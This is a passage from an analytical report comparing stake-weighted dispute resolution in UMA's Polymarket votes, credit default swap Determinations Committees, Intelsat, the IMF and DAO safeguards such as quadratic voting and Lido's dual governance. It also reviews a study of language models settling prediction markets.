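The different periods the two covered don't explain the discrepancy either. The Journal counted a little over 300 disputes with an interested voter in a year. If 72 per cent of the 354 votes in March 2026 had involved one, that month alone would have accounted for about 255 of them.

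The counts most likely differ because the newsrooms matched voting wallets to betting accounts differently. The Journal counted direct links. If Barron's accepted looser ones, such as money passing through an intermediate wallet, it would have found more interested voters, and some of its matches might be wrong. Devor used an AI coding tool to query the blockchain, and a mistake in the query could also have changed the count.

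Small differences in how reporters match voters to bets can have large effects, because a dispute counts if even one voter had a bet on it. Suppose 300 people vote in each dispute, and each has a 0.4 per cent chance of holding a bet that reporters can trace. The chance of finding at least one such voter is 1 − 0.996³⁰⁰, or about 70 per cent. If a stricter matching rule reduces the chance per voter to 0.07 per cent, the chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − 0.9993³⁰⁰, or about 19 per cent. The example assumes that voters bet independently, which is unrealistic because they often respond to the same arguments, but it shows that the two newsrooms could get such different results from much the same voters.

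Both percentages could also be undercounts, since a voter who bets through an unconnected wallet would probably not appear in either. They also don't show how many of the votes were controlled by voters with bets. A dispute counts the same whether the voter with a bet held 50 tokens or was the largest holder.

### Did the interested votes change any rulings?

Polymarket told Barron's that only 0.21 per cent of its markets had led to a vote by UMA token holders in the previous 12 months. The share of the money is much higher, because disputes are more common in large markets. In April 2026, UMA votes settled 230 contracts with more than $1 billion in total trades, according to Outlook Money. Polymarket's users traded $26.2 billion in the first quarter, or about $8.7 billion a month, so these contracts' trades equalled roughly a ninth of a typical month's total. The comparison is approximate,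 because people may have traded some of the contracts for many months.

Polymarket also said that slashing gives voters strong reasons not to vote against a verifiable result, whatever bets they hold. This is unconvincing because the penalty is so small compared with even a modest bet.

A fall in the token's price could be a stronger deterrent. UMA fell from about $0.51 when Barron's published its report to $0.40 by 23 June, a drop of just over a fifth. All three investigations and the Strategy ruling came during those six weeks. Lost trust in the votes may explain some of the drop, but the price had already fallen 98 per cent from its 2021 peak, and other causes could explain the rest.

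The most relevant reply came from Lambur, who told Barron's that the interested votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". This could easily be true, because most of UMA's voters hold few tokens. But it depends on what the interested voters would otherwise have done with their tokens. Suppose stakers hold 20 million tokens, so that a ruling needs 13 million. Yes receives 14 million, of which 2 million come from voters who own Yes shares. If those voters had abstained, Yes would have fallen 1 million short.

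| What the interested voters do | Votes for Yes | Share of staked tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote Yes | 14 million of 20 million | 70% | Yes |
| Abstain, with tokens still staked | 12 million of 20 million | 60% | No ruling, and the vote goes to another round |
| Withdraw their stake before the vote | 12 million of 18 million | 67% | Yes |

The result would have been different if the interested voters had abstained, but not if they had withdrawn. Lambur, as Devor quotes him, does not say which case he had in mind.

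Testing his claim would take three sets of records for every dispute: the votes and their weights, the links between voting wallets and Polymarket accounts, and the bets in those accounts when voting started. The first set is already public once voters reveal their votes. With all three, researchers could recalculate each ruling without the votes of people who had bet on the outcome, and study any rulings that changed. Polymarket is in the best position to do this because it can see more about its customers than an outsider can.

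The recalculation would still miss any influence that interested voters had over others. In the Trump–Xi dispute, removing the large holder's tokens would not undo the announcement's effect on other voters. To detect that influence, researchers would have to compare the times of Discord messages with the times of votes and trades. UMA's voters can change a vote until the secret phase ends, so the order of these changes might show who was following whom.

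Even a clean result would show only that interested voters had not decided the rulings, not that the rulings were correct. The Ukraine case shows the difference, because its large holder may have had no bet. To test whether the rulings were correct, somebody who did not know the results would have to judge the same disputes independently.

### Comparing the rulings with language models

In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (April 2026), Wen, Zhou and Huang tried something close to this with AI. They collected the records of about 140,000 Polymarket events in October 2025 and found 558 with at least one dispute, of which 259 had reached a final result. They told five language models to search the web for information from before each decision and to settle the market under its rules. Each model answered three times, and they used its majority answer.

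DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the official result in 232 of the 259 markets, or 89.6 per cent. Qwen Max agreed in 231, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 228 and GPT-4o in 203. A version of GPT-4o built for web search did worst, with 185. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 96 per cent of the markets, so its answers rarely depended on chance.

These figures measure agreement with the voters, not accuracy. If the voters were wrong in a market, a model that got it right would lose a point, so a better model might score lower. The models may also have seen the answer, since only an instruction limited them to information from before the decision. Wen and colleagues compare the results with chance but not with a simpler rule, such as always answering No.

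Some of the study's 259 official results were also not decided by a token vote. The study included every market with at least one dispute, but a market goes to a vote only after a second challenge. In the typical sequence it describes, a disputed proposal is followed by a new proposal and then a result, without a vote. The markets settled this way probably had easier questions, so agreement with actual token votes could be lower than 89.6 per cent.

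The 27 markets in which DeepSeek V3.1 disagreed with the result may be the most useful part of the data. People who did not know the outcome could first check the evidence for markets where several models gave the same answer against the official one. Different models make some of the same mistakes, so their agreement would not prove an error, but it would be an easy way to find likely ones.

Wen and colleagues also asked whether language models could predict disputes from a market's rules alone. They mixed 549 disputed markets with 549 undisputed ones, so guessing would be right half the time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o was right 40 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that disputes come mostly from events and conflicting reports, not from unclear wording.

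The Strategy market fits that conclusion, because its question looked clear until the company disclosed a May sale in June. The suit market fits less well, since an argument about what counts as a suit was predictable. A model's failure to spot ambiguity also doesn't prove that there was none. But if the researchers are even partly right, clearer rules will prevent fewer disputes than their advocates hope, and someone will still have to judge the rest.

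### What had changed by December 2026

At a Harvard event in March 2026, Coplan called the dispute process "messy" and promised improvements without giving details. Two months later, the reform plans were on indefinite hold, according to CryptoRank's summary of a Bloomberg report. The 2025 limit on who may propose results had not changed who votes.

Some prediction markets settle without token votes. Polymarket's American platform does not use UMA, although most of the company's trading takes place on its international platform. Hyperliquid, a rival exchange, launched markets in May 2026 that its network's operators settle with automated news software and a data source that they name in advance. This removes the vote but would not by itself have avoided the Strategy dispute, because somebody would still have had to decide beforehand whether the software should look for the date of the sale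 or the date of the announcement.

Smith (2026) reported in *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets* that in October 2026 Polymarket was testing a new version of its system with "modular oracles". Modular parts should be easier to replace, so Polymarket could in principle use different judges for different kinds of market. That would not by itself end the token votes, and in December UMA token holders were still the final judges on the international platform.

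## Does the same pattern appear where stakeholders judge without tokens?

Interested parties also judge their own cases in bodies without tokens. The banks and funds that trade insurance against default vote on whether a borrower has defaulted, and critics suspect them, as they do UMA's voters, of voting to favour their own bets. But these firms vote under their own names, and three independent lawyers decide if the vote is too divided. Some organisations of states also weight votes by stake, and their largest member has had its clearest advantage when the rules were written.

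### Sui's vote to take back stolen money

A May 2025 vote on the Sui blockchain falls between token voting and these older bodies. The voters' power came from staked tokens, but they were the network's operators and were deciding how to respond to a single theft.

On 22 May a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui. Jakobson reports in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* that Sui's operators, called validators, froze $162 million of it before the thief could move it. They could not return the money themselves because a transfer needs the account holder's signature, so Cetus asked for a vote on changing the software.

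Under the rules in Sui Foundation's *Cetus Incident Response Onchain Community Vote*, each validator had votes in proportion to the tokens staked with it, including its customers' tokens. More than half of the stake had to vote Yes or No, and Yes had to beat No. Validators with 90.9 per cent of the stake voted Yes, and the vote closed after two days instead of the planned seven. If validators with 40 per cent of the stake had abstained instead of voting Yes, Yes would still have led by 50.9 per cent to at most 9.1.

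The Sui Foundation, which supports the network, left its own stake out of the count to stay neutral. It had good reason to, because Cetus planned to cover part of its customers' remaining losses with a loan from the Foundation.

Supporters of the vote can point out that nobody seriously disputed the theft and that the remedy was narrow. The new code let one address make two predetermined transactions on behalf of the thief's two accounts. The money went to a wallet that required four of six keys. Cetus, the Foundation and OtterSec, an auditing firm, held two each. Cetus and the Foundation could therefore have moved the money without OtterSec, although the Foundation promised to sign only if another keyholder could not.

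The main objection to the vote is that Sui's validators showed they can move anyone's tokens without the owner's signature if enough of them agree, and they may next use that power on someone who is not a thief. In 2020 Steem's community used a similar power to disable the votes on tokens that TRON's founder had bought. Ethereum's community split when its users voted to restore funds stolen in an earlier hack. Sui's token holders could move their stake to a validator they agreed with, but they had only two days to do it.

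Sui's validators mostly had to choose a remedy, since the facts were clear. In the market for default insurance, voters also have to decide the facts, and large payments depend on their decision.

### Traders who rule on defaults

A credit default swap (CDS) works like insurance on a debt. The buyer pays a fee, and the seller pays out if the borrower suffers a "credit event", such as a bankruptcy, a missed payment or a restructuring that forces losses on lenders. The buyer does not have to own any of the debt, so a CDS can also be a bet on a default.

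Before 2009 each buyer had to notify its own seller of a credit event, and sellers sometimes refused to pay. Many firms were buyers in one contract and sellers in another, so one refusal could hold up a chain of payments. After the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, the head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York pressed the industry for a better system. According to a Bloomberg report in the NZ Herald, executives of the largest dealers and fund managers met at Goldman Sachs and designed one in which firms like theirs would decide for everyone whether a credit event had occurred.

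Five regional Determinations Committees now do this. *Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), a review by the law firm Linklaters for the industry's trade body, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), describes how they work. Banks get seats broadly according to how much they trade credit default swaps (CDS), and other firms must meet requirements such as having $1 billion of assets under management. Stake therefore helps determine which firms get seats, but each member has one vote regardless of its stake.

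The rules provide for ten dealers and five other firms, but fewer want to serve. The list that took effect in April 2026 has seven global banks, one regional dealer and three investment firms, Citadel, Elliott and Pimco, according to DC Administration Services' *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* (2026).

A Determinations Committee needs 80 per cent of the votes to rule on a credit event, so three dissenters out of 11 voters can block a ruling. The question then goes to an external review panel of three independent people with relevant experience, who read written arguments, can hear advocates for each side, and give a binding answer. A minority therefore cannot win by holding out, because that only sends the case to reviewers who have no vote of their own to defend. At UMA, a vote that falls short goes back to the same voters.

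### What the public can and cannot see

The committees publish how each firm voted but not which contracts it held. ISDA has argued that this is enough because regulators can compare the votes of the firms they supervise with those firms' positions. That comparison would directly test whether members vote to benefit their own positions, and would do so much better than outsiders can. The Linklaters review could not settle the question either, because ISDA had asked the reviewers not to examine the substance of any decision.

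The regulators do not seem reassured by what they can see. Most of those the reviewers interviewed named conflicts of interest as their main concern. One recalled that banks also had conflict policies when they submitted figures for LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark, and that some banks manipulated it anyway.

The conflict-of-interest rules have large gaps. Since 2016 each member has had to promise that it has written policies on conflicts, and the person who decides its vote must be "sufficiently independent" of the trading business. But that person may know whether the firm stands to gain, and the rules do not stop a trader from lobbying that person. Several members told the reviewers that their own policies were stricter. The committees' secretary does not check whether members keep their promises.

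Members also have to vote even if they have a conflict, unless the borrower is the member itself or an affiliate. IFR's *Credit Suisse saga exposes CDS market’s creaking infrastructure* reports that Credit Suisse recused itself from questions about its own debt in 2023, which left 11 firms to vote.

### Argentina, 2014

The Argentine default shows why recusal is difficult. Elliott, a hedge fund that had fought Argentina for years over unpaid bonds, had bought CDS on the country while sitting on the committee. A finding of default would pay CDS buyers as much as $532 million. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that Elliott's representative asked to be excused from the vote, which no member had done before. The rules did not allow it, and a firm that abstained twice in a term would lose its seat. Elliott and all the other members voted Yes.

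Since the vote was unanimous, the ruling would have been the same without Elliott. Bloomberg's sources also said conflicts exist on almost every vote, so a strict recusal rule might leave nobody to decide.

Pimco's vote in the same case is more suggestive. The committee was choosing which Argentine bonds to include in the auction that sets the size of the payout. Adding some cheap yen bonds would make sellers of protection pay more, and Pimco alone voted against it. One of its funds had sold protection on an index that included Argentina, so the vote matched the fund's financial interest. Pimco may still have had good reasons for its view, and it lost the vote.

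Unanimous results can overstate how much members agree. Before the binding vote, an official often took an informal poll, which let members see where the others stood and avoid sending the case to outsiders. Some people told the Linklaters reviewers that members are reluctant to cast a minority vote because other traders have accused dissenters of voting in their own financial interest. Publishing each firm's vote therefore discourages obvious self-dealing but may also discourage honest disagreement.

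In the committees' sixth year, ISDA pointed out that they had missed the 80 per cent threshold only twice in well over 1,000 questions. Many of those questions were as simple as whether a company had filed for bankruptcy, so we can learn more from the few that split the members.

### Ardagh, 2025

The best recent test is Ardagh, a maker of glass and metal packaging. In 2025 it agreed with its lenders on a rescue that would require holders of its unsecured notes to exchange them for shares. On 7 October, a trader asked the European committee whether the agreement already counted as a restructuring. Ardagh announced on 12 November that it had completed the deal.

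The date mattered because of how the payout works. After a credit event, an auction sets a price for the borrower's debt, and sellers pay the difference between that price and the debt's face value:

payout = size of contract × (100% − auction price)

The auction price tends towards the price of the cheapest eligible debt. Suppose, with made-up prices, that Ardagh's secured debt traded at 95 per cent of face value and its unsecured notes at 20 per cent. A €10 million contract would then pay €0.5 million if only the secured debt counted and €8 million if the unsecured notes did too. The unsecured notes could count with an October date, but by November they had become shares, so sellers would probably have paid much less with a November date.

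The EMEA Determinations Committee's *Determinations Committee Decision* (2025) of 21 October lists the votes. Bank of America, Barclays, BNP Paribas and Mizuho voted Yes. Citibank, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and all three investment firms voted No. Neither side was close to nine votes, and later votes on the October and early November dates also failed.

Some of the voters had other interests in the company. Alderson writes in *Ardagh CDS trigger referred to external panel after splitting DC* that Deutsche Bank was one of the holders of related notes who might have delayed the rescue. We can't tell from this which ruling suited the bank, since it may also have bought or sold protection.

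Three barristers took over the case and had to decide whether an agreement can "bind all holders" of a debt before the company has met every condition for carrying it out. In their *Decision* (External Review Panel of the Determinations Committee, 2025), published on 15 December, all three answered Yes. They reasoned that a contract binds its parties even if some conditions remain, and that the other noteholders were bound too because the terms of their notes required them to accept what a large enough majority agreed. The lawyers for No had argued that only trivial conditions could be left open. The panel objected that the lawyers had described this test in six different ways and that a committee could rarely apply it from public information.

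Jones Day's *Important Guidance on Restructuring Credit Event Triggers Under ISDA Definitions* (2025) estimates that the ruling affected contracts with a face value of more than $3.5 billion. If a simple majority had been enough in October, seven interested firms would have settled it the other way. This doesn't prove that the seven voted for their own positions, because the question was hard. The panel thought the wording alone gave no clear answer and rejected one of the two arguments for Yes. But Ardagh shows that the high threshold and the outside panel can change a result.

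The dispute then moved to the auction. Arini Capital Management, which had sold a lot of protection on Ardagh, argued that the unsecured notes should not count because they were already due to become shares under the October agreement. It accused the committee of trying "to reverse-engineer a particular economic outcome", according to The Irish Times' *Hedge funds battle over CDS of Coulson’s junk-rated Ardagh* (2026). Two rival funds filed arguments against Arini. The committee rejected Arini's challenge on 9 January, and in March it approved the auction terms by nine votes to one, with Goldman Sachs against and Deutsche Bank abstaining.

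External review is slow. The panel ruled 69 days after the first question, and the committee published the final auction terms only in March (Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees, 2026). The committees received 142 questions in the five years before the Linklaters review and answered about 57 per cent of them within 30 days.

### Why the committees have lasted

The legal scholar Dan Awrey criticised the committees because the dealers who resolve disputes over the contracts are also parties to them. In a passage that the Linklaters reviewers quote, he warned that dealers might "vote their book" and trade favours between cases. His argument about incentives is hard to rebut.

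Yet the people Linklaters consulted broadly agreed that the committees usually reach the right result. Nine of them were committee members, who could be expected to say so, but the reviewers thought they would still have heard about any widespread dissatisfaction.

Repeated dealing probably helps, because a firm that stretches a definition to win one case may face the same precedent when it holds the opposite position. UMA voters have less reason to worry about this, since a ruling on whether a president wore a suit will rarely affect their next bet. The committee members' representatives are also usually lawyers with professional duties, and the firms themselves can face regulators and lawsuits. Several firms told the reviewers they worried about being drawn into litigation. The owner of an anonymous wallet has much less to fear from a court, because a claimant would first have to identify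 them.

The same pressures drive members away. The reviewers blamed departures on the workload, the conflict procedures and the legal risk. Departures also reduce the number of dissenters needed to force an outside review, from four with 15 voters to three with 11.

Traders still control much of the process around the votes. A committee normally hears a question only if at least one voting member agrees to, or two if the person asking wants to stay anonymous by submitting it as a "general interest" question. Linklaters' *Proposed Amendments to the ISDA Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee Rules* (2026) would make acceptance automatic for questions about many widely traded borrowers. The draft would also have committees publish fuller reasons for their rulings, but without linking any view to a member, and with dissents only if the voting members unanimously agreed.

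Since 2025 a separate Governance Committee has been responsible for these rules. A July 2026 resolution by the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2026) lists 18 member firms, of which 13 are banks or investment firms, and eight of those 13 also vote on defaults. The two committees therefore come mostly from the same industry. But the industry has accepted part of the criticism. When ISDA announced a new independent administrator in June 2026, its general counsel spoke of "moving towards a non-market-participant decision-making body", according to Mondo Visione.

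### Intelsat: from control to a veto

Governments have used stake-weighted votes for decades, mostly to decide policy and spending. Intelsat, which some researchers now suggest as a model for AI, is a good example because its voting weights changed while it was running.

Intelsat at first based each member's votes on its use of the satellites, which it estimated from international telephone traffic. Under the interim agreements of 1964, the United States started with 60.1 per cent, according to Forethought. New members could receive no more than 17 per cent in total, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion to make room, so the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. These figures don't quite fit together, since a 17 per cent cut would leave 49.9 per cent, but either way the United States expected to keep about half of the votes.

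The smaller members got some protection, because fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the United States needed at least some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days. The European members together could therefore delay a budget, but they could not stop it if Canada, Japan and Australia sided with the United States.

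| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Definitive agreements, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 60.1% at the start | No more than 40%, whatever its use |
| Support needed for important decisions | American votes plus 12.5%, or 8.5% for some after 60 days | Two thirds |
| Could the United States block them alone? | Yes | Yes, if it held more than a third |
| Who managed the system | COMSAT, an American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition to 1979 |
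| Separate regional satellite systems | Not allowed | Allowed, through a set procedure |

The 40 per cent cap took away the United States' majority, but a member with 40 per cent can still block anything that needs two thirds. The changes in the table suggest that outcomes changed with voting weight. While the United States had most of the votes, an American company ran the system, and the members ruled out regional rivals. Washington also got the type of satellite it wanted, in high orbits that suited developing countries. But the votes may not have caused all of these outcomes. The United States had a large technological lead in 1964, which gave it votes and bargaining power, and by the 1970s both had weakened.

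Intelsat's members took most decisions unanimously. It could adjust partly because the interim agreements obliged the members to negotiate new ones. European governments had accepted poor terms in 1964 partly because they expected to be stronger later. Intelsat also chose among competing suppliers on price and quality, which left a large member less room to reward its own firms. The organisation lasted until 2001, when its members privatised it under pressure from competitors.

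### The IMF: a veto over the weights

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, also weights votes, but its largest member can protect its own share. These details are less certain than the Intelsat history because they come from Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note that draws partly on conversations with language models.

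Each member's votes depend mainly on its quota. A formula produces a suggested quota from the size of the country's economy, its openness to trade and finance, the variability of its foreign receipts, and its reserves. It then raises the result to the power of 0.95, which helps smaller members slightly. For example, a country that scores 20 times as high as another gets a calculated quota only about 17 times as large. About 5 per cent of all votes are "basic votes", which members share equally.

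The formula doesn't set the quotas by itself. Changing them takes 85 per cent of the votes, and only the United States has more than 15 per cent, so it is the only member that can block a change on its own. That includes any change that would cost it the veto, whatever the formula suggests. Intelsat's members had set a time for renegotiating the weights, but at the IMF the largest member has to consent first.

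The United States can veto changes to quotas but not loans, which need a much smaller majority. Any influence it has over lending must therefore be informal or depend on the support of other members. The Fund's executive board tries to reach consensus and rarely takes formal votes, so it is hard to tell from its record who gave way. Members who can count the votes in advance may not bother to oppose a result, as with the informal polls on the Determinations Committees.

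Developing countries complain that they have too few votes at the IMF and that its loan conditions are too strict. At the World Bank, which has similar voting rules, they say that lending favours countries on good terms with its creditors. These complaints fit the theory that lending follows voting power, but borrowers would probably dislike strict conditions under any voting rule. A better test would compare the loans and conditions offered to countries close to the largest shareholders with those offered to other countries in similar financial trouble.

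States have been more careful about weighting votes in courts than in lending bodies. The organisations in Forethought's overview that weight votes by contribution or trade are mainly development banks and commodity bodies, while international courts generally decide by majority with equal votes. Powerful states may accept equal votes in court partly because they can often refuse to bring a case there. Even so, governments that insisted on weighted votes over loans and satellites have generally not asked for them in court.

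## Which safeguards have reduced capture?

Vetoes held by someone outside the vote have worked best. Such a veto, or a refusal to certify the proposal, stopped five of the ten known attacks in which someone acquired tokens to win a DAO vote. Rules that try to spread votes more evenly have worked less well, mainly because blockchains don't record whether two wallets belong to the same person.

### Caps and square roots

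The most direct way to limit large holders is to make their tokens count for less. A cap ignores tokens above a limit, and quadratic voting gives each wallet votes equal to the square root of its tokens. Holders can defeat both by splitting their tokens across more wallets. With a cap of 100 votes per wallet, someone with 10,000 tokens in one wallet has 100 votes, but splitting them evenly across 100 wallets gives them 10,000. Under quadratic voting, the same split raises their votes from 100 to 1,000.

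Quadratic voting earned its good reputation in settings where voters could not split their holdings among several accounts. The economists Lalley and Weyl proved that charging V² credits for V votes is the best pricing rule under their assumptions, because people then buy votes only until another one costs more than it is worth to them. Their proof requires each person to have a single verified account, and they warned against high-stakes use without one, as Bennett and colleagues point out. *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (2025) describes simulations in which adding quadratic voting to a system of elected network operators raised turnout and made stakes less concentrated. If votes in that system depend only on wallet balances, the benefit would last only until large stakers opened more wallets.

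Bennett and colleagues estimated how much splitting tokens across wallets would reduce the cost of an attack. For the ten most recent finished proposals at each of five DAOs, they calculated the cost of matching the votes of everyone who had taken part. At Uniswap, this would cost an average of $302.6 million with one vote per token, but $74,900 with quadratic voting and the best possible split. At ENS, Compound, ZKsync and Arbitrum, it would cost between $9.7 million and $72.2 million with one vote per token, but between $6,400 and $34,700 with quadratic voting and the best possible split.

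The attack is cheap because the other voters each keep their tokens in one wallet, where quadratic voting fully reduces their voting power. If large holders split their tokens too, the cost would rise again, but quadratic voting would no longer limit anyone. The estimate also assumes that no additional voters oppose the attacker, although a visible attack might bring out more.

Identity checks make it more expensive to split tokens across many wallets. In the Uniswap example, an attacker who puts the same $74,900 in a single wallet gets only 1/259 of the votes needed. By a rough calculation, getting enough votes with that budget would take about 134,000 wallets, each holding about 28 cents' worth of UNI and costing about as much in fees. If the attacker also had to buy a proof of identity for each wallet, the best plan would use fewer wallets with more tokens in each.

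| Voting rule at Uniswap | Approximate cost of matching the usual voters |
|---|---|
| One vote per token | $302.6 million |
| Quadratic, wallets free to open | $74,900 |
| Quadratic, each wallet needs an identity that sells for $10 | $450,000 |
| Quadratic, one wallet per person and no way to cheat | $5 billion |

The last two rows ignore the rise in UNI's price that such purchases would cause. They show that quadratic voting works very well if the identity check is perfect and very badly if people can buy identities cheaply. Real systems fall in between. Worldcoin verifies people through body scans, BrightID through their social connections, and Gitcoin Passport through evidence from their other accounts. According to Bennett and colleagues, all such systems have to trade off privacy, openness to everyone and resistance to fraud, and when a treasury holds millions, attackers can buy other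 people's credentials for much less than they stand to gain.

Even a perfect identity check doesn't stop people from acting together. Under quadratic voting, a hundred members with 100 tokens each have 1,000 votes, ten times as many as one person with the same 10,000 tokens. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) shows that quadratic voting can also make bribery cheaper. To gain 100 votes, a briber could pay one holder of 10,000 tokens or ten holders of 100 tokens each. If everyone sells their votes at the same price per token, the ten small holders cost a tenth as much. The briber saves less if small holders care about the result, since their votes now matter more and they may ask for a higher price.

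Bennett and colleagues recommend combining quadratic voting with a second requirement. In one design, a proposal has to pass both a quadratic vote and an ordinary token vote, so an attacker who splits tokens across accounts still has to win the token vote. In another, a proposal has to pass the quadratic vote and receive Yes votes from a minimum number of verified people. Either design would make attacks harder, but the first gives large holders a veto and the second excludes people who refuse identification.

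### Better delegates

Delegation lets small holders give their votes to someone with time to read proposals, which should help them, but in practice it also concentrates votes in a few hands. Madhwal and colleagues calculated a median Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 0.25 for delegated votes, the same as if four delegates had equal shares and everybody else had none.

Part of the reason may be how people choose delegates. Tally, a site where many holders pick one, lists those with the most votes first by default. Messias and Ide (2025) argue in *Fairness in Token Delegation* that this makes powerful delegates more powerful, whatever their views. They would like to match holders with delegates who share their priorities, much as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat matches voters with parties.

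To find out whether delegates represent the people who delegate votes to them, Messias and Ide collected forum discussions from 14 DAOs and tried to link the writers to wallets. They linked 445 of Tally's 86,445 delegates with reasonable confidence. Their final dataset had 391 wallets and 15,259 posts. They used a language model to extract what each writer cared about, then sorted the writers into groups, such as those concerned with treasury management or technical upgrades.

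The weakest part of Messias and Ide's study is its conclusion that delegations are "frequently misaligned" with holders' stated priorities. The main text doesn't report how often delegates voted against those priorities, and it describes five groups of writers, although the sizes given for four of them already add up to all 391. People who post on governance forums are also unusual, and most token holders never state priorities that a researcher could check.

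In the study's blockchain data, about 92 per cent of delegations at Uniswap were from wallets to themselves, so most people who activated their votes there kept them. At ENS, a naming service for Ethereum addresses, about 71 per cent went to somebody else, and one delegate had at least half of the delegated votes. Better matching of voters to delegates would therefore matter more at ENS than at Uniswap. Tally could test the idea cheaply by showing some visitors the delegates in random order and comparing their choices with those of other visitors.

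Paying attention to delegates can at least raise turnout. At Lido, the largest service for staking ETH, ten public delegates held about 25 million of its LDO tokens in 2025, compared with 87 million active in binding votes, according to Lido's *GOOSE-2025 & EGGs-2025 Final Report*. Only one vote missed its quorum that year, down from three in 2024. Higher turnout makes it harder for an attacker to win a vote unnoticed, but ten delegates now have more than a quarter of the active votes.

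### Locks and waiting periods

Rules about time work better against borrowed votes. If a DAO counts only tokens that people held before the proposal appeared, a loan that lasts one transaction gives the borrower no votes. This rule would have stopped the attack on Beanstalk. Other DAOs give tokens more weight the longer their owners have held them or backed a proposal. 1Hive, a small DAO, calls this conviction voting.

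Patient buyers can get around these rules. The 29 addresses that won the Compound vote in July 2024 had been buying for about four months, so a one-month waiting period would probably have only delayed them. Bennett and colleagues note that an attacker who splits tokens across wallets can also fill those wallets months ahead. They also considered a refundable deposit for each wallet, but it would tie up the attacker's money without costing much in the end, and confiscating it as a punishment would require someone to decide which wallets belong together.

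Locks have kept out last-minute buyers, but long locks have also deterred honest holders. At Curve, for example, many holders handed their votes to Convex. A shorter lock might keep more of the protection without creating a market for avoiding the lock, but nobody appears to have tested which length works best.

A waiting period after the vote helps only if someone is watching and can act. Compound had nobody with a veto, and Yuan Finance had nobody watching. An emergency council can fill both roles, but someone could bribe, pressure or persuade its few members.

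### A way out for depositors

All of these safeguards protect token holders from one another. Lido has one that protects people who have no vote. The service takes deposits of ETH, stakes them to help run Ethereum, and gives each depositor a token called stETH. Holders of a different token, LDO, decide how the system works. They could vote to send depositors' withdrawals to another address, and depositors might have to wait weeks or months to leave because Ethereum limits how fast stakers can exit.

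Since July 2025, a system Lido calls dual governance has let depositors delay the result of such a vote. After LDO holders approve a change, it waits for three or four days (Lido's *Guide to Dual Governance* gives three and Lido's *Dual Governance 101* gives four). During this time, anyone who objects can lock stETH in a special contract. If objectors lock 1 per cent of all stETH, the wait grows by at least five days. It increases with the amount locked, up to a maximum of 45 days at 10 per cent. If the increase is linear, locking 4 per cent would bring a wait of about 18 days.

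LDO holders can cancel the proposal at any point, and the objectors can then take their tokens back. If LDO holders don't cancel it and 10 per cent is still locked when the time runs out, a "rage quit" begins. No change can take effect until the objectors' stETH has been turned back into ETH, which moves to a contract that LDO holders do not control.

Depositors who object by leaving in a rage quit must wait another 60 to 180 days for their money. Small holders would find it hard to gather 1 per cent of all deposits within a few days, while one large depositor could do it alone and delay a useful upgrade. A Lido contributor explained in the forum thread for Lido's *LIP-28 Dual Governance* that treasury decisions do not go through the system, so it would not obstruct a raid like the one at Compound.

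Lido added committees for cases that the rules don't foresee. If governance is stuck for a long time, a "tiebreaker" of three groups can force a proposal through when two of the groups agree, which takes as few as six people. An emergency committee of seven can suspend the whole arrangement with four votes. With five, it can return control to LDO holders alone, which removes the depositors' protection. Three of the seven members work on Lido and the others come from security organisations, so the Lido members need only one outside vote to suspend the arrangement and two to remove the protection.

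The emergency committee's powers were due to expire on 20 June 2026. Lido contributors later proposed in the same thread to extend them for another year, because AI-assisted tools were finding more and more flaws in well-audited code, including Lido's. All seven members agreed to stay. The reason is good, but it will probably still apply in June 2027, and the powers would not be very temporary if their holders kept renewing them each year.

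There is little evidence yet of how dual governance works under pressure. Lido's report on 2025 credits it with reducing risk and improving institutions' confidence, but mentions no case in which depositors used it. It may have deterred harmful proposals, or nobody may have wanted to make one. Deposits don't help to answer the question, because Lido lost stakers in 2025 while yields were falling across Ethereum. LDO holders also voted for this limit on their own power, by about 53.6 million tokens to 20,006. A large holder who planned to exploit depositors would have had a reason to oppose it, so either there was no such holder or they had too few votes to matter.

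On Cardano, another blockchain, a second group of voters has already stopped a proposal. Members elect delegates, and the "pools" that run the network also vote on some questions. A 2026 proposal would have cut the minimum fee that pools charge from 170 to 75 ada, Cardano's currency, and changed memory limits. The delegates approved it, but it expired in September with the support of pools holding 34.5 per cent of pool stake, short of the 51 per cent it needed, according to DRepTalk's *Cerkoryn submits the 75 ada minimum pool fee cut on its own*.

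The pools had an interest in keeping the fee, though some may simply not have voted. Soon afterwards, the fee cut was proposed again without the memory change, in a form that pools cannot vote on. This time the delegates failed to approve it, with 44.2 per cent support, according to DRepTalk's *Cardano proposal to lower the minimum pool fee to 75 ada expires*. A veto for the people affected can therefore protect a group's income as easily as its rights, and whoever writes the proposal may be able to avoid the veto.

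### Juries drawn at random

For disputes over facts, another option is to have a small jury vote instead of every token holder. Kleros, an online service for settling disputes, draws a jury for each case. People who want to serve lock up its token, PNK, in a court for a subject they know, such as website design. The more they lock up, the more likely the program is to select them, according to the Kleros white paper. Jurors who vote against the final result lose some of their tokens to those who agreed with it.

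The losing side in a Kleros case can appeal to a jury with twice as many jurors plus one, according to *Kleros*, an introduction on the news site Inquirer.net. A jury of 3 becomes 7, then 15, then 31. After enough appeals, a case can move to a more general court and finally to the General Court. Fees rise with the size of the jury, which would favour rich parties, so Kleros lets anyone contribute to either side's fees and rewards those who backed the winner.

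Appeals make it harder for a minority to win by luck. If someone controls 30 per cent of the staked tokens and the program draws each juror independently, their chance of getting a majority of the jury falls with each appeal, but it rises if they control 60 per cent.

| Jurors | Chance of a majority with 30% of the stake | Chance of a majority with 60% of the stake |
|---|---|---|
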